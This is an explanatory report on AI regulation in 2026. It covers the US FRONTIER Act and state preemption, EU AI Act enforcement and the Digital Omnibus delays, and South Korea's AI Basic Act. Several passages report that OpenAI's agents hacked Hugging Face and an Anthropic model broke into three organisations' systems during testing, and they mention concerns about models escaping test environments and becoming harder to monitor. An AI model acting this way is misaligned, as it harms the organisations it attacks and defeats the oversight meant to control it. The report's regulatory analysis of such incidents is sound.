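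The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's AB 1, which would place evaluators inside AI labs, seems to be the kind of state bill the act would block.

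The table compares these two bills with the ban of 2025.

| | State rules it would override | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | Nearly all state AI regulation, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits twice a year, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July 2026) | New duties on developers in three areas | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

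Preempting state laws therefore doesn't always loosen the rules. The 2025 ban would have loosened state rules without adding federal ones. The FRONTIER Act would tighten the rules for developers in the 47 states without a frontier-model law of this kind, and would add an audit requirement that California and New York lack. But it would also prevent states from going further, even if the federal rules turned out to be too weak.

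Other members of Congress wanted stronger federal powers over AI. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a bipartisan group introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The September Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws.

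Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so even a company that favours regulation may prefer one federal rule to several state ones.

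### The midterm elections and a federal floor

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. AI was rarely a leading campaign issue, according to Smith, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want from AI law. But a ban on state AI laws that adds no federal duties, like the one in 2025, has almost no chance of passing in a Democratic Congress.

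On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption". A federal floor is a minimum standard, so states can keep stricter laws. A federal ceiling is also a maximum. Suppose Congress gave developers ten days to report a critical safety incident:

| | Deadline under current state law | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
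| California | 15 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 10 days | 72 hours |
| A state with no such law | None | 10 days | 10 days |

A federal deadline that barred states from setting shorter ones would tighten the deadline in most of the country but loosen it in New York and Illinois. Letting states keep shorter deadlines would avoid that loosening.

Deadlines are easy to compare, but the comparison gets harder when laws also differ in what they cover. A state might require reports within a day but only when someone dies, while federal law allows ten days but covers every break-in. Someone would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists this among the open questions about Trahan's plan. Companies would also lose much of what they want from preemption under a federal floor, because they would still have to follow the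 strictest state's rules.

Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump is president until January 2029. He has demanded one federal standard in place of 50 state ones, which a federal minimum that states could exceed would not provide. The FRONTIER Act also lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Democrats insist on letting states set stricter rules and Trump insists on stopping them, Congress may well pass nothing, which would leave the state laws in force.

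### Does the race with China require one national rule?

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies have to follow many sets of rules at once because state laws differ. Complying takes time and money, which Bondi's memo describes as especially hard on start-ups. Supporters say this slows AI development at American companies and lets China catch up.

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, so the first step is plausible for AI law as a whole. It is weaker for frontier models, because only three states have laws on them and a company can publish one safety framework that satisfies all three. The point about start-ups hardly applies to these laws, since their main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. It applies better to a start-up that uses AI to screen job applicants in several states.

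According to Quinlan, many state officials see their laws on deepfake scams, discrimination and job losses as filling a gap left by federal inaction. This is a good argument against a ban that would put nothing in place of state law, but it is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, which would fill part of that gap.

Even if all three steps are right, they support a uniform rule rather than a weak one, because a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a lenient one. China has binding national AI rules, and Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act, with its twice-yearly audits, as a way to keep the United States in the lead. Rivalry is a reason for looser rules only if the safety duties themselves slow companies down enough to matter. Trump often argues that they do, but the sponsors of the main House bills did not rely on that argument.

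### Did the threats discourage states?

Federal threats can weaken state rules even if they fail in court and Congress, if lawmakers drop bills for fear of being sued or losing a grant. Colorado is the most likely example of this. According to StateScoop, a working group set up by Polis proposed substantial changes to Colorado's AI Act in March 2026, but by late April no legislator had introduced a bill based on them. The Justice Department intervened on 24 April, and Polis signed the act's replacement 20 days later.

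The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up Colorado's change, though the legislative session was also about to end. The push to loosen the law began months before Trump's order. Technology companies had complained about the law's cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions. The replacement loosened the rules Colorado had scheduled, but federal pressure probably explains the speed of the change better than its content.

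Elsewhere the threats seem to have had little effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier-model laws with no votes against it in the state House, and California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September.

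These examples cannot rule out that federal pressure deterred some legislators from writing bills, because nobody keeps a record of unwritten bills. States that depend heavily on federal grants or cannot afford a long lawsuit have more reason to hold back than California does.

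## What did the European Union enforce, and what did it delay?

In the summer of 2026 the European Union began to enforce its rules for developers of powerful AI models and postponed its rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, delayed the duties on such high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. On 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. By December, according to press reports, it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

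### Two sets of duties

The AI Act has one set of duties for companies that build general-purpose models and another for AI systems with a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a very powerful model therefore has duties even if nobody uses the model for anything sensitive, and a CV-sorting program can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and old.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test those models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

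The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, but it can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The US state laws are more rigid because they don't cover models below their threshold, however capable those models are.

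High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan as examples. The second is AI used as a safety part of a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements, often through an internal assessment.

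The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Both sets of legal duties were broad and needed practical instructions. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, but the European standards bodies that were supposed to write technical standards for high-risk systems fell far behind.

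### The legal status of the code of practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on model providers began. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

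Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. If a company follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding duty. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes explicit that the code gives no such presumption, and the code has only "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's option of approving the code through a formal legal act, which would have given it general validity across the EU. This is a small loosening, because the Commission had never used that power.

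### The safety chapter, step by step

A company that follows the safety chapter begins by writing a framework that explains how it will carry out the other steps and who is responsible for them. It gives the framework to the AI Office. For each model it then works through the following process:

1. **Risk identification.** The company lists the systemic risks the model could pose. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also looks for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describes how each could lead to harm.
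2. **Evaluation.** It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. Independent outside evaluators must test it too, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.
3. **Acceptance criteria.** The company has defined in advance how much risk it will accept, usually as levels of dangerous ability, with a margin for error. It compares the test results with these levels.
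4. **Safeguards and security.** It adds safeguards against misuse and protects the model's weights from outside hackers and from its own staff.
5. **Reporting.** It sends the AI Office a report on the model that justifies the decision to release it. After the release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

For example, a company might decide not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and set the limit at 50 percent on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If a new model scores 60 percent, the company has to add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks answers about making such viruses, and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable under its own criteria. It cannot go ahead after only publishing the result.

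None of the three US state laws requires a company to hold back a model in this way. The code's weakness is that the company still writes the criteria. A lenient company could set the limit at 90 percent, although it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

Under the code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Unlike California's law, the code covers a cybersecurity breach that injures nobody.

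### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

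The US government's mission to the EU objected to the code in the spring of 2025. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, partly so that Europe could keep up in the global AI race. The Commission refused, published the code a week later and let the duties on models begin on time. The drafters had made some concessions. An earlier draft required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but this is not one of the four compulsory risks in the final code. The main safety steps remained, which is evidence against the strong claim.

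### The first requests for information

The duties on AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above the fines in the US state laws.

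The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

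Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, because many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

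### OpenAI and Anthropic

By October the AI Office was asking about that summer's break-ins, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

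The Commission later asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety.

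On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law or fined either one. The requests still count as a tightening because they begin enforcement. They also have a firmer basis than the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the same companies, because the AI Office can enforce duties written for powerful AI models.

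The AI Office's capacity is more doubtful. In the first half of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. These 40 people oversee the most advanced models of every company that sells in Europe. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

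### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Whether the Commission can punish anyone for the break-ins depends on a research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes.

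People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. There are several ways to argue for this:

- OpenAI and Anthropic both have powerful models on the European market. The Act requires them to keep assessing and reducing the risks of those models, and the tests could reveal weaknesses in security practices that cover released and unreleased models alike.
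- Both companies signed the code, which applies to a model's whole life cycle, including its development.
- The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is attacking other organisations over the internet has left the laboratory.

The last argument is weaker than it looks because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended to test a model on Hugging Face. The argument from the code also has a problem, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law it helps companies follow. The duties attached to released models therefore seem the safest basis for a case. If any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

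Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notification does not prove that the Act applies, since a cautious company might report an incident just in case.

An unreleased AI model that hacks a company without injuring anyone could fall outside both California's law and the EU's rules. California's law covers unreleased models but few incidents without injuries. The EU's code of practice covers such incidents, but the AI Act, which the code supports, may not apply until the developer releases the model.

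### How long the Omnibus delays the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026. National governments approved it two weeks later, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for the listed high-risk uses had been due to begin within the following week.

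| Rules | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk: listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
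| High-risk: safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delays are a loosening compared with the schedule, though not compared with the start of 2024.

For some products, the delay will last longer than the table suggests. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. If a company starts selling a CV-sorting system in March 2027, for example, the original schedule would have required it to comply from the first sale. Now the company can sell the system without complying, and can keep selling the same version to new customers after December 2027. The Omnibus confirms that the date of the first sale counts for the whole product line. Companies update most software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives them a reason to launch before the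 deadline and avoid major redesigns after it. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption is temporary.

### What the Omnibus simplified

The Omnibus also changes the content of some duties:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must only "take measures to support" such knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, can use simpler technical documentation. Fines for the mid-caps have a lower ceiling.
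- AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes in a product does not count as a safety part. It still does if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.
- AI in machinery, such as factory robots, moves out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Where another product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can switch off the overlapping duty in the AI Act.

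The first change clearly loosens a minor duty. The effect of the machinery change depends on what the Commission writes. If it copies the Act's requirements faithfully and on time, factory workers will have the same protection under a different law.

Parliament and the national governments rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts and kept two duties in a lighter form. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with encouragement from governments. It had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system used in a sensitive area if they consider it too limited to be high-risk. Companies must still register such a system and document why they think it is not high-risk, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

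### What it left alone and what it strengthened

The duties on general-purpose models, the threshold of 10^25 operations and the eight bans in force since February 2025 stayed the same. New transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must tell users they are talking to an AI, and people who publish deepfakes must label them.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over finished AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. It is now the only supervisor of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and make its promises legally binding.

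A company that defies the AI Office can also face a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue. For a company with revenue of €10 billion a year, or about €27 million a day, the maximum would be roughly €1.4 million a day. These powers tighten the rules by the definition used here, although they are part of a law whose official purpose is simplification.

### A ban on sexual deepfakes

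The Omnibus added a ninth banned practice, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the national governments added the ban to the Commission's proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of such images of real women and children around the start of 2026.

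A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for making this material, such as a "nudification" app, or a general image generator that can easily and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A person or business that uses AI breaks the ban only by intentionally using it to make the material, so producing an image by accident does not count.

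This is more lenient towards companies than Minnesota's ban, but the EU's maximum penalty for a banned practice is far higher, at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Why did the EU postpone the high-risk rules?

The official reason for the delay, given in the Omnibus, is that the technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The missing standards were a real problem. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard each company has to guess what that means for its own product. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead so that companies could plan.

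Virkkunen's statements fit this explanation fairly well. In September 2025 she opposed delaying the Act but stressed that the standards had to be ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The standards were not ready, and two months later the Commission proposed the delay.

Competitiveness better explains two changes in the Omnibus that late standards do not justify: relaxing the duty on staff knowledge and extending relief for small companies to mid-sized ones. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential report of September 2024 that heavy regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) quotes this line to explain why the Commission wanted to cut regulatory burdens. In September 2025 Draghi also called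 for a pause of the high-risk rules. The Omnibus itself cites competitiveness as a reason to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and other product laws.

This gives some support to the weak claim that rivalry makes rules less strict than they would otherwise be, because Draghi was comparing Europe with the United States and China, but the concern was mostly about growth and sales. There is little sign that the EU feared losing a race to build the most powerful AI.

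American pressure is the hardest reason to assess. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission denied that it was giving in. If it had been, it would probably have started with the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies and which the US mission had opposed. Instead, the EU left those duties unchanged and began to enforce them. American companies also sell many high-risk systems in Europe, so pressure may have contributed to the delay, but it does not explain why the EU postponed the duties on those systems while enforcing the ones on general-purpose models.

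A better explanation is that the EU loosened the rules that cost its own companies most. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose complaints reach every national government. The model rules apply to a small number of developers, of which Mistral is the most prominent European one. The EU may have wanted to help its industry compete, or it may simply have been responding to voters and lobbyists.

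### Does the delay hollow out the law?

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus and changes to data protection law in November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups opposed the package and called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The case against delaying the AI Act's rules is that people will go on losing jobs, loans and benefits to AI systems that nobody has had to check for bias. Systems that companies launch in the meantime may escape the duties for years. The EU will also find it harder to persuade companies that the new dates are final, because it postponed the rules days before they were due, and companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 would have done better to wait.

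Others think the Omnibus changes little. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), organisations would be mistaken to treat it as a broad pause in European AI regulation. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks it changes little, but she regrets this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only gained time. Industry representatives generally welcomed the postponement, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*.

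The text of the Omnibus mostly supports those who see little change. The law still contains the list of sensitive uses and nearly all the duties on high-risk systems. If the new dates hold, a CV-sorting system launched in 2028 will face almost the same requirements as under the 2024 Act. But none of these duties will apply when someone applies for a job in 2027. The best test of the hollowing-out view will also come in 2027. The delay will start to look like a repeal if the standards are late again and the EU postpones the duties a second time.

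### The withdrawn liability directive

The EU also abandoned a proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission had put forward in September 2022 to help people sue when AI harmed them. Normally a person who sues has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That is difficult when only the company knows how the system works. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the person then proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

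The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National governments had made almost no progress on the directive in more than two years. Some critics linked the announcement to Vance's speech in Paris, which came around the same time, but the Commission would have prepared its list of withdrawals well before the speech. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and blamed lobbying by the technology industry.

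The directive never became law, so its withdrawal removed no existing or scheduled duty. The withdrawal loosened the rules only in comparison with what the Commission had planned.

The EU's new product liability rules will close part of the gap when they begin to apply on 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving carelessness. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV-sorting system in 2027 will therefore have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, without the help in obtaining evidence that the directive would have given.

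## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require, and is it enforced?

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, becoming the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to pass a comprehensive AI law. The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Companies now have to tell people when a product uses AI, label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in areas such as hiring and health care. However, the government has suspended fines and nearly all investigations until at least January 2027. The act also puts safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but when it took effect, the government believed that no model anywhere met the criteria.

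### One law to promote and regulate AI

The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both main parties, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

The act probably has broad support partly because much of it helps the AI industry. Its first article, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists protecting human rights and strengthening "national competitiveness" as purposes. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of contents (2026) shows 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry, including start-ups, training data and data centres, and ten on ethics and trust. Only some of those ten put duties on companies.

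ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) describes South Korea as the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in one statute. ITIF admired the ambition but thought the act's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine it.

Much of the detail is in an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a vote in parliament. The science ministry drafted the decree and enforces the act.

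### Notices and labels

The act applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build other firms' AI into their own products. It also covers companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). People who only use an AI product have no duties under it.

A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. It must also label the output, in a way that depends on how realistic it is. An app that draws cartoon maps can put an invisible, machine-readable mark in the file. If an app makes a realistic video of a minister announcing a tax cut, users must be able to recognise clearly that the video is artificial. Companies are exempt from some or all of these duties if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal, according to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종).

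### High-impact AI

AI is "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas the act lists. These areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loans, school assessment and decisions by public bodies. The government can add others by decree.

Suppose a company wants to sell Korean employers a system that ranks job applicants. Before the launch, it must work out whether the system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to decide. If the system is high-impact, the company has to:

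1. set up a plan for managing the risks,
2. prepare a way of explaining the system's results,
3. protect its users,
4. have a person supervise the system, and
5. document all this and keep the records for five years.

It must also publish the main points of its plans, along with the supervisor's name and contact details. The Act encourages but does not require an assessment of how the system affects people's basic rights, though public bodies must give preference to products that have had one.

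These duties may currently apply to very few products. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government said no service in South Korea was high-impact. The government counted only fully automated systems, and gave self-driving vehicles that need no human driver in some conditions as a possible future case. On that reading, the company selling the ranking system could avoid the duties because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter rarely looks past the first ten names.

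### The most powerful models

The safety duties for powerful models apply only to a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, uses the most advanced AI technology, and could have a broad and serious effect on people's basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the ministry. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* would also require a report within seven days of a serious incident.

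Officials presented these duties as the first of their kind in any national law. But Jie reports that, as of January 2026, the government believed no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. The duties would therefore have had no immediate effect.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites both the EU's threshold and California's higher one, and the ministry adopted California's. The two extra conditions, which California's law doesn't have, narrow the coverage further, since a model can exceed the threshold and still fall outside the rule.

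The government's assessment is almost a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since. Some lawmakers already consider the act inadequate for these models. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety.

### Foreign companies and fines

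A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if, in the previous year, it had at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in total revenue, at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day in the year's last three months. A smaller company must also appoint one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. The representative submits safety results to the ministry and helps the company comply.

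The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Jie writes that the ministry can fine a company only after it ignores an order, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* shows that two of the duties carry a fine even without a prior order.

| Duty | Who has it | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses AI | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
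| Appoint a local representative | Large foreign companies | Fine |
| Label generated content | Providers of generative AI | Order to correct or stop, then a fine if ignored |
| Manage risks to people's safety and rights | Providers of high-impact AI | Order to correct or stop, then a fine if ignored |
| Manage and report the risks of the most powerful models | Developers of models that meet all three conditions | Order to correct or stop, then a fine if ignored |

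The fine is trivial for a company with enough revenue to need a representative. An order to stop offering a product could cost the company far more, but the penalty for ignoring that order is also at most 30 million won.

### The grace period

In November 2025, two months before the act took effect, the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. It also suspended investigations, except in extreme cases such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. The duties have applied since January 2026, unlike the EU's high-risk duties, which lawmakers postponed, but a company that ignores them risks little until the grace period ends.

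During this period the ministry has run a support desk for companies' questions. By September 2026 it had received 461 queries online, 212 of them about notices and labels, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The queries suggest that the law is changing what some companies do even without fines, and they show that many companies still do not know what it requires.

The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension. The federation considers the transparency rules unclear and points out that the ministry has not finalised its notice on the responsibilities of high-impact AI providers (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). It quoted an AI developer who feared having to rebuild systems if the provisional standards changed.

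This is a reasonable argument for delaying fines over high-impact AI, and it resembles the EU's official reason for postponing its own rules. It is less convincing for the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, because a company can meet that duty with a sentence on the screen. The ministry could start fining companies for missing notices in January and delay the other fines.

Small companies also say they are unprepared. In a survey of 101 start-ups, only 2 percent had a compliance plan and were carrying it out. The results came out in January 2026, so they are poor evidence of how ready start-ups are now.

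By 8 December the government had not announced whether it would grant an extension. Officials said at the start of the year that this would depend on international standards and market conditions, and the EU's delay gives them a precedent. They have recently tried to reassure both sides. On 6 November Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, promised to align other ministries' AI laws with the act so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe (조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

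Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has held up South Korea's approach as a model for other countries. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that AWS was attracted by the emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year. AWS sells AI services, so it has an obvious interest in mild enforcement.

### The amendments of 2026

Parliament amended the act at the end of December 2025, before it had even taken effect. Some of the changes began in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. They are almost entirely support for the industry and for people who have trouble using AI:

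- Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods and services.
- The state can help people pay for AI products if they would otherwise struggle to use them.
- Ministries can use a government venture fund to back AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.

The draft decree for these changes lets an industry association certify which products qualify for preference in public purchasing (법무법인 세종, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The association confirms that a product contains AI, not that it is safe. The amendments added articles to the chapter on industry but none to the chapter on trust and safety.

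A further amendment, passed in October 2026, requires government-funded projects that build AI training data to share it through a public platform, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. This new duty is meant to help developers rather than to make AI safer.

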